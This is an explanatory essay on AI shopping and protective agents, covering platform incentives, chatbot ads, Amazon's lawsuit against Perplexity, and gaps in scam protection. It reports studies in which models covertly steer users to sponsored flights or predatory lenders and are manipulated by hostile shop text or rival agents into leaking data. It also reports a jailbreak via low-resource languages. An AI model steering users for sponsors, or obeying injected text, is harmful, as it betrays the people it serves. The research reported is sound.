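A candidate's supporters and opponents would agree that a fake bank email is spam, but many would disagree about the candidate's own emails. In a 2022 study of the 2020 American elections, Hassan Iqbal and colleagues signed up new email accounts to candidates' mailing lists. Gmail sent most of the right-wing candidates' emails to spam but only a small share of the left-wing candidates', while Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of the left-wing candidates' emails to spam. The difference may not have been deliberate, since filters learn partly from senders' habits and users' reports. The Republican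 National Committee sued Google, and a court dismissed the case.

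## Who controls the assistant, and whether it can be deceived

Most people use whatever email filter and browser settings a company chose for them, and they will probably get their AI assistant the same way. The company that sets the default then also chooses which assistant protects them from manipulation. This is a small problem if the threat is a scammer's fake bank email, but a serious one if the company earns money from what its users buy.

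### Platform agents and agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect the first successful assistants to be platform agents. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already have the users, data and money, and can buy or undercut small rivals. AI companies such as OpenAI may want to become platforms themselves.

They worry about whom such an agent works for. A lawyer represents one side, while a go-between deals with both and may take a cut from each. Platforms are go-betweens, as when an online shop helps buyers find products and also sells the best positions on the page to sellers. A platform agent could play the same double role in nearly everything a person does online.

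Kapoor and colleagues think this would deepen surveillance. Today's targeted ads rely on statistical patterns across billions of people and rarely sway any one person. An agent that handled somebody's email, shopping and calendar would know them "like a close friend" and could choose its arguments and timing to suit them. Users would also be more locked in, because an assistant that had learned about them for years would be much more useful than a new one. And people who left their research to the agent would be less likely to notice that it favoured certain sellers.

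The alternative they propose is an agent advocate, which the user controls and which has no obligations to a platform. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a social network and pass on the posts without the tracking, or bargain with a seller's agent directly. They make three demands to bring this about:

- Governments should make capable AI models that no platform owns widely available, along with the computing power to run them. Otherwise a company could withdraw its model from any advocate that threatened its business.
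- Agents need open standards for communicating and for safety. These would include credentials that identify who is responsible for an agent, and clearinghouses that check deals between agents for fraud and collusion.
- Regulators should stop platforms from shutting out rival agents, for example by forbidding them to block agents from their ordinary pages, and should make sure users can take their data elsewhere.

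Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody can yet guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a loyal company may later change direction. Adblock Plus did something like this when it began earning money from ads it let through. Open models would help because another company could use them to build a replacement, but users would still have to notice the change and switch.

Adoption may be a bigger problem. Small companies would make most of the advocates, and they don't make phones or browsers on which they could preinstall them. People would have to opt in, and the three demands would not change that. Regulators could go further and require phones to show new owners a choice of assistants, as European rules already do for some browsers and search engines. Given such a prompted choice, many people would probably pick the name they knew.

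### Where the company and the user want the same thing

An agent run by a large platform might well protect users from outside criminals better than an independent advocate would. Large companies have the reach, data and security staff, as Google showed with two-step verification and Gmail's spam filter, while an independent advocate on one phone would see only its own user's messages. Google also has a strong reason to stop account thieves, because they lose it money and users' trust.

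Even with fraud, a company's interests don't always match its users', because a company that sells ads loses revenue when it rejects a suspicious advertiser. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

A default also multiplies whatever the agent does, good or bad:

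average benefit = coverage × (losses prevented − losses caused)

Suppose people lose an average of $100 a year to scams, and a platform agent prevents half of that. It also handles $3,000 of each user's shopping and steers them to products that cost 2% more than necessary. Each user saves $50 on scams and loses $60 on shopping, so if 90% of people use the agent, the average person is $9 a year worse off. An advocate that prevented the same fraud without steering anyone would save each of its users $50, but if only 5% of people had one, the average gain would be $2.50.

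The figures are invented, but they show why a small bias could matter so much. People shop often but rarely meet a convincing scammer. They would also notice the agent stopping a scam, but they probably wouldn't notice the 2%.

### What assistants do when somebody pays for a recommendation

Chatbots have begun to carry ads. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google put ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began a pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026, which reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. When it announced the pilot, OpenAI said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic announced the next month that it would keep Claude free of ads.

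Outsiders cannot easily check whether paid influence stays out of the answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to real shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. An auditor would therefore have to ask the same question many times to find a bias, because a single odd answer could be chance variation. These results are not evidence that anyone paid for a recommendation.

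Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not order them to. Each model then chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

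The models also treated users differently according to their apparent wealth, recommending the sponsored flight to an average of 64% of those who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This apparent consideration for people with less money did not extend to loans. When a user needed money and the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71% of the time.

Newer models may behave better, and a company that wanted to protect its users could train them to. The range from 28% to 83% suggests that developers have a lot of control over how their models behave. But a company that wanted more sales could write firmer instructions than the mild ones in the experiment.

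Maier and colleagues repeated the study with ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI and found similar results. They then tried a simple defence where the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for OpenAI's.

This fix is very easy, but each user has to know about it and remember to use it. A user-side agent could add the request to every shopping question automatically. The request would work less well if the assistant left the cheaper flight out of the table, which was unlikely in an experiment with only two flights. A price table also doesn't help someone whom a model sends to a payday lender, as the ten open models did in 95.8% of trials.

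The flight studies did not include human customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

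| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade people to take them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

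In the last column, anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, unlike disclosing a chatbot's instructions in the political persuasion experiment. Buyers can learn from a label that somebody paid, but not what the chatbot left out.

Just putting the sponsored books first had little effect. If the same is true of other products, most of the danger comes from the assistant itself promoting them, and OpenAI is right to promise to keep ads out of the assistant's answers.

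The experiment did not show that buyers were worse off. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when they could swap it for $1. After the researchers revealed the persuasion, the share who kept it was only about 5 percentage points lower. The harm would be larger if sponsors paid to promote overpriced products, as in the flight study.

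An assistant can also favour a sponsor without praising anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine an assistant that chooses its questions to suit a sponsor. If the sponsor's camera has an excellent zoom, the assistant asks how much the user cares about zoom and never mentions weight. The user answers truthfully, and a second program that has no information about the sponsor recommends the camera. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that such influence can leave no passage to label as "Sponsored". A user-side agent could avoid the problem by searching for the best camera itself.

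### The data a good assistant needs

An agent can make that search only if it has information about what its user wants. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025) that a good assistant will need access to a person's most intimate interactions, and so will hold more information about them than their email provider or phone does. It will have to keep that information private, disclose the right parts when necessary and get the facts right. Schneier writes that "no current AI system is even close".

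The proposed solution is to keep the data apart from the AI. Each person would have a personal data store and decide which assistants could read which parts of it, and for how long. They could also see who had read it, correct mistakes and withdraw permission. Specialists could then work on securing the data while AI companies worked on the models.

This would weaken the lock-in that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because a new assistant could start with all the information the old one had. It would also help against attacks that change data instead of stealing it, which privacy rules tend not to address. For example, if someone altered the store to list a fraudster as an old family friend, a guardian that trusted old family friends would let the fraudster through.

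However, the store can't ensure that an assistant acts in its user's interest. Once a platform's agent has permission to read that its user is lonely and has just inherited money, the user depends on the company not to exploit that information. People would also have to manage the permissions, and most would presumably accept the default settings. Schneier has a commercial interest in the idea because he works on such a system at Inrupt, though that doesn't make his diagnosis wrong.

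### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

An advocate also needs access to the places where its user shops, reads and talks. The main legal test of this so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can log in to the user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them.

According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's agent in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar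 California law. Amazon alleged that the agent had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission and without identifying itself as an agent.

Both companies claimed to be defending the customer. Perplexity replied that people have a right to choose their own assistant and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Sriram and Nair, 2025). Amazon had already warned Perplexity about the risks to customers in a letter (Amazon, 2025), which cited a news report that Comet would read an obvious phishing email, open the malicious site and ask its user for their bank login. Both complaints have some merit, because Amazon sells advertising that an agent could skip, and an agent that falls for phishing is dangerous to have inside somebody's account.

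On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. The judge thought Amazon would probably win, because a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on August 4.

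The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that the Assistant was a tool.

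The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They found that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon had argued that the agent might not find customers the best price or product, but the judges considered its evidence of harm weak.

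The ruling addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws. The result might be different for a more independent agent, or for one whose maker's servers contacted the website directly. The ruling also left Amazon free to set terms of service for its customers. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

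Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. The dispute with Perplexity is still open, and courts have yet to decide how far a website's terms can keep out a customer's agent.

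Under the August ruling, the safest design for a protective agent runs on the user's device and reads only what the browser has already displayed. A warden could work this way, and it would have a better legal case than Comet because it wouldn't log in, click or buy anything. The twin that Gwern wants to run in a data centre would be at greater legal risk if it fetched pages from its own servers. Designers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a privacy reason, to run the agent on the user's device.

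But the ruling doesn't require a platform to let the agent in. It can change its pages to confuse the software, ban it in the terms of service and close the accounts of customers who use it, or rely on a browser maker's rules, such as Chrome's for extensions. Few people would keep a filter they rarely noticed if it put an account they needed at risk. Kapoor and colleagues' third demand is meant for this situation. However, a rule against blocking agents would need an exception for dangerous ones, and platforms would then argue about which agents were dangerous.

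### Shops that mislead agents

An agent that gains access may still do its job badly. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation online marketplaces, including a general shop, a grocery service and a site for booking places to stay. They gave agents 52 shopping requests, each with a single best answer. For example, a user might want the lightest laptop with the longest battery life for under $1,000, and only one laptop in the shop would be best on both counts.

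Each agent tried every task in two versions of the marketplace, which had the same products and true prices. One version presented the products neutrally. The other used eight common sales techniques to promote a random set of products that never included the best one. These techniques included sponsored positions, costs that appeared late, claims that stock was running out and extras already in the basket.

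Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other. The strongest of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol with little time to reason, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. When the researchers tested the techniques one at a time on this model in the general shop, sponsored placement lowered the rate the most, from 100% to 63.3%. All eight techniques together lowered it to 51.7%.

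These were ordinary sales techniques, and the agents could have found the right product by looking further. Li and colleagues identified three reasons why they didn't:

- Agents stopped searching too soon. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, agents looked at it in all 60 runs instead of 45. They bought it in 48 runs, compared with none before.
- They invented priorities. If a user asked for low weight and long battery life, agents tended to treat whichever came first in the sentence as more important.
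- They decided before checking the facts. Some rejected the best product because they had confused its list price with the price the user would pay.

Buying the second-best laptop counted as a failure, just as buying the worst did, so the drop to 17.3% doesn't mean that users lost most of their money's worth. In the hardest version, the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, and the best agent's score fell from 90% to zero because it never got past the first page. People would use an agent partly because it could read all 88 pages, which few human shoppers would do.

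Agents did much better when Li and colleagues instructed them to write down the user's aims before browsing and check their decision before paying. In the hardest version, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to 80%. Unlike warnings to people, these checks don't annoy anyone, and the agent can't get tired of them.

Dishonest sellers can go beyond sales techniques and lie to the agent. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models recommending products usually favour well-known brands, but that a rival can win a direct comparison by inventing clinical evidence. Such claims were worth about as much as an extra 0.17 points in a product's rating, and sellers can write them for free. When every brand made them, the models went back to recommending the well-known one. An agent that checked whether the evidence existed would remove the advantage of inventing it.

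Some sellers will have agents of their own. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI assistant that planned a trip by talking to an AI travel agent, which tried to sell it more expensive options and extract private information. The travel agent couldn't lie about prices, but it could exaggerate and keep asking. Without protection, the assistant gave away private data in up to 70% of tests, and in 45% the travel agent persuaded it to delete entries from its user's calendar.

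The defence was to limit what each side could send. Software turned the travel agent's messages into a fixed format, which left little room for persuasion. It also gave the assistant only the data it needed for the trip. Leaks fell below 2% and the calendar deletions stopped. The models were early ones, but the principle applies to any model, because an assistant can't give away a medical history it never received.

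*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, simulated a market of this kind, with agents for customers and for businesses such as restaurants. Customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as having a better product. Some businesses also cheated, using false credentials or text designed to redirect the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attempts, while GPT-4o and some small open models sent every payment to the cheating businesses in the worst cases. Assistants in general are still vulnerable to hostile text, although Gwern expects a model trained on one person to resist it better.

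### Weaker agents and worse deals

Because of the differences between models, people with cheaper agents may get worse deals. Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. In the general shop with all eight sales techniques, the smallest version of GPT-5.6 never bought the best product, the middle one did so 11.7% of the time and the largest 51.7%. Letting the largest model reason for longer raised its score to 90%, but the extra computation also made it the most expensive to run.

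The improved procedure narrowed some gaps and widened others. It raised the middle version of GPT-5.6 from 11.7% to 66.7% on a subset of tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model of the kind an independent advocate might use, reached only 4.2% because it couldn't follow the procedure well enough. Training it on good examples raised that to 22.9%. So a user who chose a small open model to escape a platform's influence could end up more exposed to shops' influence.

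Bargaining between agents seems to produce similar inequality. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over consumer products and found that some models got significantly better deals than others. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable offers.

Weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones, but a shopping agent probably has a harder task. It has to find the best of 70 products while the shop promotes others, and any mistake can spoil the result. Cheap agents may therefore be able to protect people from fraud long before they can protect them from skilled selling.

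Nobody has yet measured these differences among real customers, and they may shrink because cheaper models improve quickly. A year's delay would matter less if shops didn't change, but they will probably adapt to whichever agents most of their customers use.

### What the law requires companies to turn on

Governments can also influence defaults directly. Two recent laws on protective tools, one British and one Californian, leave the final setting to the user, and neither requires the tool to start switched on.

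Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest social media services to offer adults tools to see less of certain legal content, such as posts that encourage self-harm or abuse people for their race or religion. Services must also let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity. The content tools may be on or off by default, but the service must ask registered adults, at the earliest opportunity, whether they want to keep the default or change it.

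This is a prompted choice, like the question British broadband companies asked about their filters. Some people who have suffered abuse online will badly want these tools, but most users will probably leave them off if they are off by default.

The Act has stricter rules for protecting children. Services that children are likely to use must have systems designed to prevent children from seeing pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A tool that a child could turn on would not be enough. Services must also act against illegal content, including fraud, for all users. Neither these rules nor the tools for adults cover lawful manipulation of adults by an AI system.

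California's Opt Me Out Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires every browser to include a setting that sends websites a signal not to sell or share the user's personal information. The setting must be easy to find, but it does not have to be on by default. Many businesses already have to obey such signals under California's privacy law, so one click will replace a separate request to each website. Chrome users will no longer have to find and install an extension, but they will still have to know that the setting exists.

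An earlier attempt to turn on this kind of signal for everyone went badly. In 2012, Microsoft announced that Do Not Track would be on by default in its Internet Explorer browser. An advertising industry group responded that its members did not have to honour it, because the setting reflected Microsoft's choice and not the user's. No law required them to honour it. Colorado's privacy rules now reflect the same objection, and generally don't allow an opt-out signal to be on by default in a browser that comes with a device.

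The objection is weaker against a warden that runs on the user's own device. An opt-out signal works only if websites obey it, so they can dispute whether the user really meant it. A warden can warn its user about a message already on the screen without the websites' cooperation, and a phone maker could turn it on for everyone without advertisers' agreement.

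## Which groups stay unprotected

A phone maker could turn on a protective agent for every customer and still leave many people exposed. Some have older phones, some speak a language the agent handles badly, and some believe the scammer instead of the agent. If these people also lose the most to scams, average coverage overstates the protection.

### Why average coverage can mislead

Multiplying coverage by effectiveness gives the share of harm prevented only if risk and coverage are unrelated. In this invented example, the people at higher risk are less likely to have protection:

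| Group | People | Expected loss per person | Coverage | Total expected loss | Expected loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 20 | $200 | 10% | $4,000 | $400 |
| Lower risk | 80 | $25 | 41.25% | $2,000 | $825 |
| Everyone | 100 | $60 | 35% | $6,000 | $1,225 |

The 35% of these people who have protection running account for only about 20% of the group's expected losses. A tool that prevented half of its users' losses would therefore prevent about 10% of the group's total, not the 17.5% it would prevent if losses were spread evenly.

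For a tool that is equally effective for everyone, the general formula is

share of harm prevented = e × (average coverage + covariance of risk and coverage ÷ average risk)

where e is effectiveness. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. Here, the average of each person's risk multiplied by their coverage is $12.25. Subtracting the average risk multiplied by the average coverage, $60 × 0.35 = $21, gives a covariance of −$8.75. Dividing that by the average risk of $60 gives about −0.146, so the term in brackets is 0.35 − 0.146 = 0.204.

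Protecting one more person in the higher-risk group covers as much expected loss as protecting eight in the other. If all 20 people in the higher-risk group had protection, overall coverage would rise from 35% to 53%, but the share of losses covered would rise from 20% to 80%. A default that protected 90% of each group would make the covariance between protection and expected loss zero, so defaults can help by evening out coverage as well as by raising it.

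The tool can also work better for some groups than for others. Suppose it prevented 60% of losses among its lower-risk users but only 20% among its higher-risk users, who might be more likely to ignore it. It would then prevent less than 10% of all losses.

### How often each age group loses money, and how much

In American data, old people are the main victims of fraud by amount of money lost, but mostly not by number of victims.

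The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public. Its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) shows that, relative to their numbers, people aged 60 and over reported losing money less often than younger adults in 2024. About 74% of older people's reports involved no loss. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, about half of complaints from people aged 19 and under involved a loss, compared with 21% of those from people aged 80 and over, but the median loss was $189 for the younger group and $1,650 for the older one.

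FBI data reported by Fox News show a similar pattern. Americans over 60 lost $7.7 billion in 2025, more than any other age group, though people in their 30s and 40s filed more complaints.

Complaints are an imperfect guide, because fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or the Better Business Bureau, according to a study that the FTC cites. Older people may also be more willing to report a scam they avoided. In a survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 41% of people aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of younger adults. But older people have had more years to be defrauded, so this doesn't show that they face a higher risk now.

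A few very large losses account for most of the money that older Americans report losing to fraud. In 2024, those who reported a loss had lost about $22,000 on average, but the median was $900. The 5% who had lost over $100,000 accounted for 68% of the total, an average of more than $300,000 each. In 2025, reported losses reached about $3 billion, and 6% of the victims accounted for 70% of that, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). A filter that stopped every fraud below $100,000 would protect about 19 out of 20 older victims but leave more than two thirds of the losses.

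Investment scams show why the frequency and size of losses should be measured separately. Older adults were much less likely than younger ones to report losing money to them in 2024, but they cost older people more than any other kind of scam. Americans over 60 lost $1.06 billion to investment scams in 2025, up 42% in a year, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). One reason is that older people have more to lose. Baby boomers hold about 51% of American wealth, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026).

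Older people's median losses were highest for frauds that began with a phone call, and Google leaves its scam detection for calls off by default.

### Who already uses protective tools

Older people and people with less education are less likely to use the kind of software that might protect them. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of people with no education beyond high school. Use has grown since then, so these figures are a better guide to who starts early than to current levels.

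Ad blocking was also much more common among people under 35, according to the Reuters Institute's 2016 survey of news audiences. Hirak Ray and colleagues interviewed 26 people over 60 for a 2021 study of password managers. The interviewees distrusted storing passwords in the cloud more than the younger people in an earlier study had, but a relative's recommendation could persuade them to use a password manager.

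If an AI guardian spread the way ChatGPT did, young people would get it first. In the fraud data, young people seem to lose money more often, but older people have the largest losses. The share of victims protected might therefore be higher than the share of people who have a guardian, but the share of money protected would be lower.

Even among young people, many don't use AI regularly. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports that only 20% of those Gallup surveyed in the United States, Canada and Britain used it at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. An agent that worked only inside a chatbot would not reach many young people.

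### People with little money, old phones or a less-served language

It is not clear that poor people encounter more scams. A survey described in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* found that younger, affluent and college-educated people had the highest exposure. This could partly be because they spend more time online, and educated people may be better at recognising a scam when a survey asks about one.

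But counting dollars understates the harm to people with little money. Losing $500 out of $600 in savings can mean missing the rent, yet the formula would count a loss of $20,000 out of $1 million as 40 times as important. The formula works equally well with other measures of harm, such as the share of savings lost, and by that measure poor people's lack of protection may matter more.

They are also less likely to have suitable devices. In 2021, Pew found that 27% of Americans in households earning less than $30,000 a year had a smartphone but no broadband at home. Many of the tools tested so far are browser extensions, which work mainly on computers. Android's best scam detection needs a recent and often expensive phone, while a filter in the phone network, like Airtel's, works on old phones.

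Speakers of less common languages may also go unprotected, because a company has to test a detector in each language before releasing it, while AI lets scammers write fluently in languages they have never learned. Google's detectors for texts and calls support only some languages. The FTC's online complaint forms are in English and Spanish, so developers probably also have fewer examples of scams in, say, Tagalog or Haitian Creole to train a detector on.

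Safety training has lagged behind language ability before. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues gave GPT-4 harmful requests that it almost always refused in English. When they translated the requests into several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, it helped with 79% of them in at least one of those languages. Newer models are probably much better, but the study shows that a model can understand a language well enough to do harm before its safeguards work in that language.

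The experiments with wardens can't show how well wardens would protect these groups. Wachowiak and colleagues recruited from an online panel and accepted only people who were fluent in English, had taken part in at least five previous studies and had never had their work rejected. The participants were under 30 on average, so few can have been over 60. People with that background are used to reading instructions on a screen carefully. The warden reduced manipulation by 54% in this sample, but that figure may not hold for a hurried 75-year-old. Nobody has tested whether it would be lower.

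### People with cognitive impairment

Trouble recognising scams can be an early sign of dementia. In a 2019 study, Patricia Boyle and colleagues asked 935 older Americans without dementia about their habits and beliefs concerning scams, such as whether they found it hard to end a call from a telemarketer. The researchers then followed the participants for about six years on average. People with low scam awareness were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, even after adjusting for earlier scores on memory and thinking tests.

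A 2021 study by Lauren Nicholas and colleagues of more than 81,000 older Americans living alone found that those who were later diagnosed with dementia had begun missing bill payments up to six years before the diagnosis. Any protection that starts with a diagnosis would come too late for many of them, and people in the early stages have no obvious reason to look for it sooner.

Warnings also work poorly for these users, who may understand a warning but forget it before the scammer calls again. A guardian agent could instead delay an unusual payment or alert someone the user chose while still well. It would need a record of that choice, because a confused user might later withdraw permission if a scammer told them to.

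### Children who give a false age

Research published by Ofcom in 2022 found that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account with an adult's age, so protections for teenagers would not cover them. Some of these children never claimed to be adults, because a ten-year-old who enters a birth date that makes them 13, the minimum age on many platforms, will be treated as 18 when they are really 15.

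Parents often can't correct a false age because they don't know the minimum age. ISPreview reported in 2019 that only 28% of British parents whose children used Instagram knew it was 13, as did only 21% of parents of Snapchat users. Children with less supervision may be both more likely to have a false age and more at risk. If so, figures for the share of all teenagers covered, such as those for Instagram's Teen Accounts, would overstate the share of harm covered.

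Age checks can narrow this gap, but a scam filter that runs for users of all ages avoids it. Age limits are needed mainly for restrictions that adults would not accept.

### People who trust the manipulator

Forethought concedes that the people who most need a guardian are unlikely to adopt one. Turning guardians on by default can reach these people, but it can't make them believe a warning. Someone in a romance scam may have a guardian, read its warning and decide that it is wrong.

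Scammers can tell victims in advance that someone, such as a jealous daughter or an interfering bank, will try to stop the relationship. A warning then seems to confirm what the scammer said. In 2025, Britain's financial regulator reviewed how banks handled romance fraud and found that some victims had misled their bank about why they were making a payment. According to the FTC, older Americans were 39% more likely than younger ones to report losing money to a romance scam, so these victims overlap with the group that suffers the largest losses.

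A guardian might do better to suggest a test than to tell the victim they are being scammed. It could suggest withdrawing a large part of the supposed investment or asking for an unplanned video call. Neither test is conclusive, because a scammer can return a small sum or fake a video. But both let the victim discover a problem without first having to accept that the person they love is a criminal.

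AI companions create a similar problem because the trusted party is itself a product. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study reported in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to Gault. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This is a correlation, so lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both.

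*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, reports that greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Tracking people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but the study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so other changes in people's lives could explain part of the link.

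Most young people with an AI companion are probably not so attached that they would reject every warning about it. About 93% of those in the Gallup study had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. The share who rated it high ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia.

In an 11-country survey, most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults online had social interactions with AI. A company that wanted to sell these users something could use both what they had confided and the trust they had developed.

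The Collective Intelligence Project reports that, in a survey of about 1,058 people in 70 countries, respondents trusted AI companions more than almost any institution but did not trust the companies that made them. This suggests that someone attached to a companion who would dismiss the warning "your companion is manipulating you" might accept "the company earns a commission if you buy this". Nobody seems to have tested this with such users. Their trust in the companion could help protect them from outsiders, because someone who ignores their family might listen when their chatbot says that an investment is fake.

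### What happened when people who rarely look for help got it

A trial of labels for news websites gives some evidence about what a tool can do for people who might not have chosen it. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, encouraged a randomly chosen group of American adults to install NewsGuard, a browser extension. In search results and social media feeds, it puts a green shield next to news sources that its journalists consider reliable and a red one next to those they consider unreliable. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and also recorded which sites 968 of them visited.

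After three to four weeks, the labels had made no detectable difference to the average quality of the news people read. They also did not reduce belief in false claims about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement, probably because most people had little to gain. More than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers recorded had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks before the trial.

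Among the tenth of participants who read the least reliable news, the average reliability score of their news rose by 5.4% while the labels were running. In the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging and the free labels stopped working, it was 8.6% higher. People may have learned which sites to avoid, but the result could also be chance, because the group was small and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They found no significant improvement among older people or those with weaker digital skills.

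If the result for the worst tenth is real, a tool can have a worthwhile benefit that barely shows in the average. A 5.4% improvement for one person in ten and none for anyone else averages out at about 0.5%, which the trial could not have detected. Developers should judge a protective tool partly by its effect on the people at greatest risk, and enrol enough of them in trials to measure that effect.

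Reaching these people outside a trial is harder. Aslett and colleagues offered an incentive to install the extension, but those who installed it were still slightly better educated, richer and more digitally skilled than those who did not. The share who installed it is unclear, because the paper gives 95% in one place and between 53% and 57% in another. More encouragingly, those who installed it had been reading slightly more unreliable news than those who refused, so it did reach some of the people who needed it.

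In a more recent trial, reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested an extension that reordered posts instead of labelling them. The 1,256 participants used X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model read posts as they loaded, and the extension moved those expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up or down the feed. Seeing fewer such posts for ten days made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

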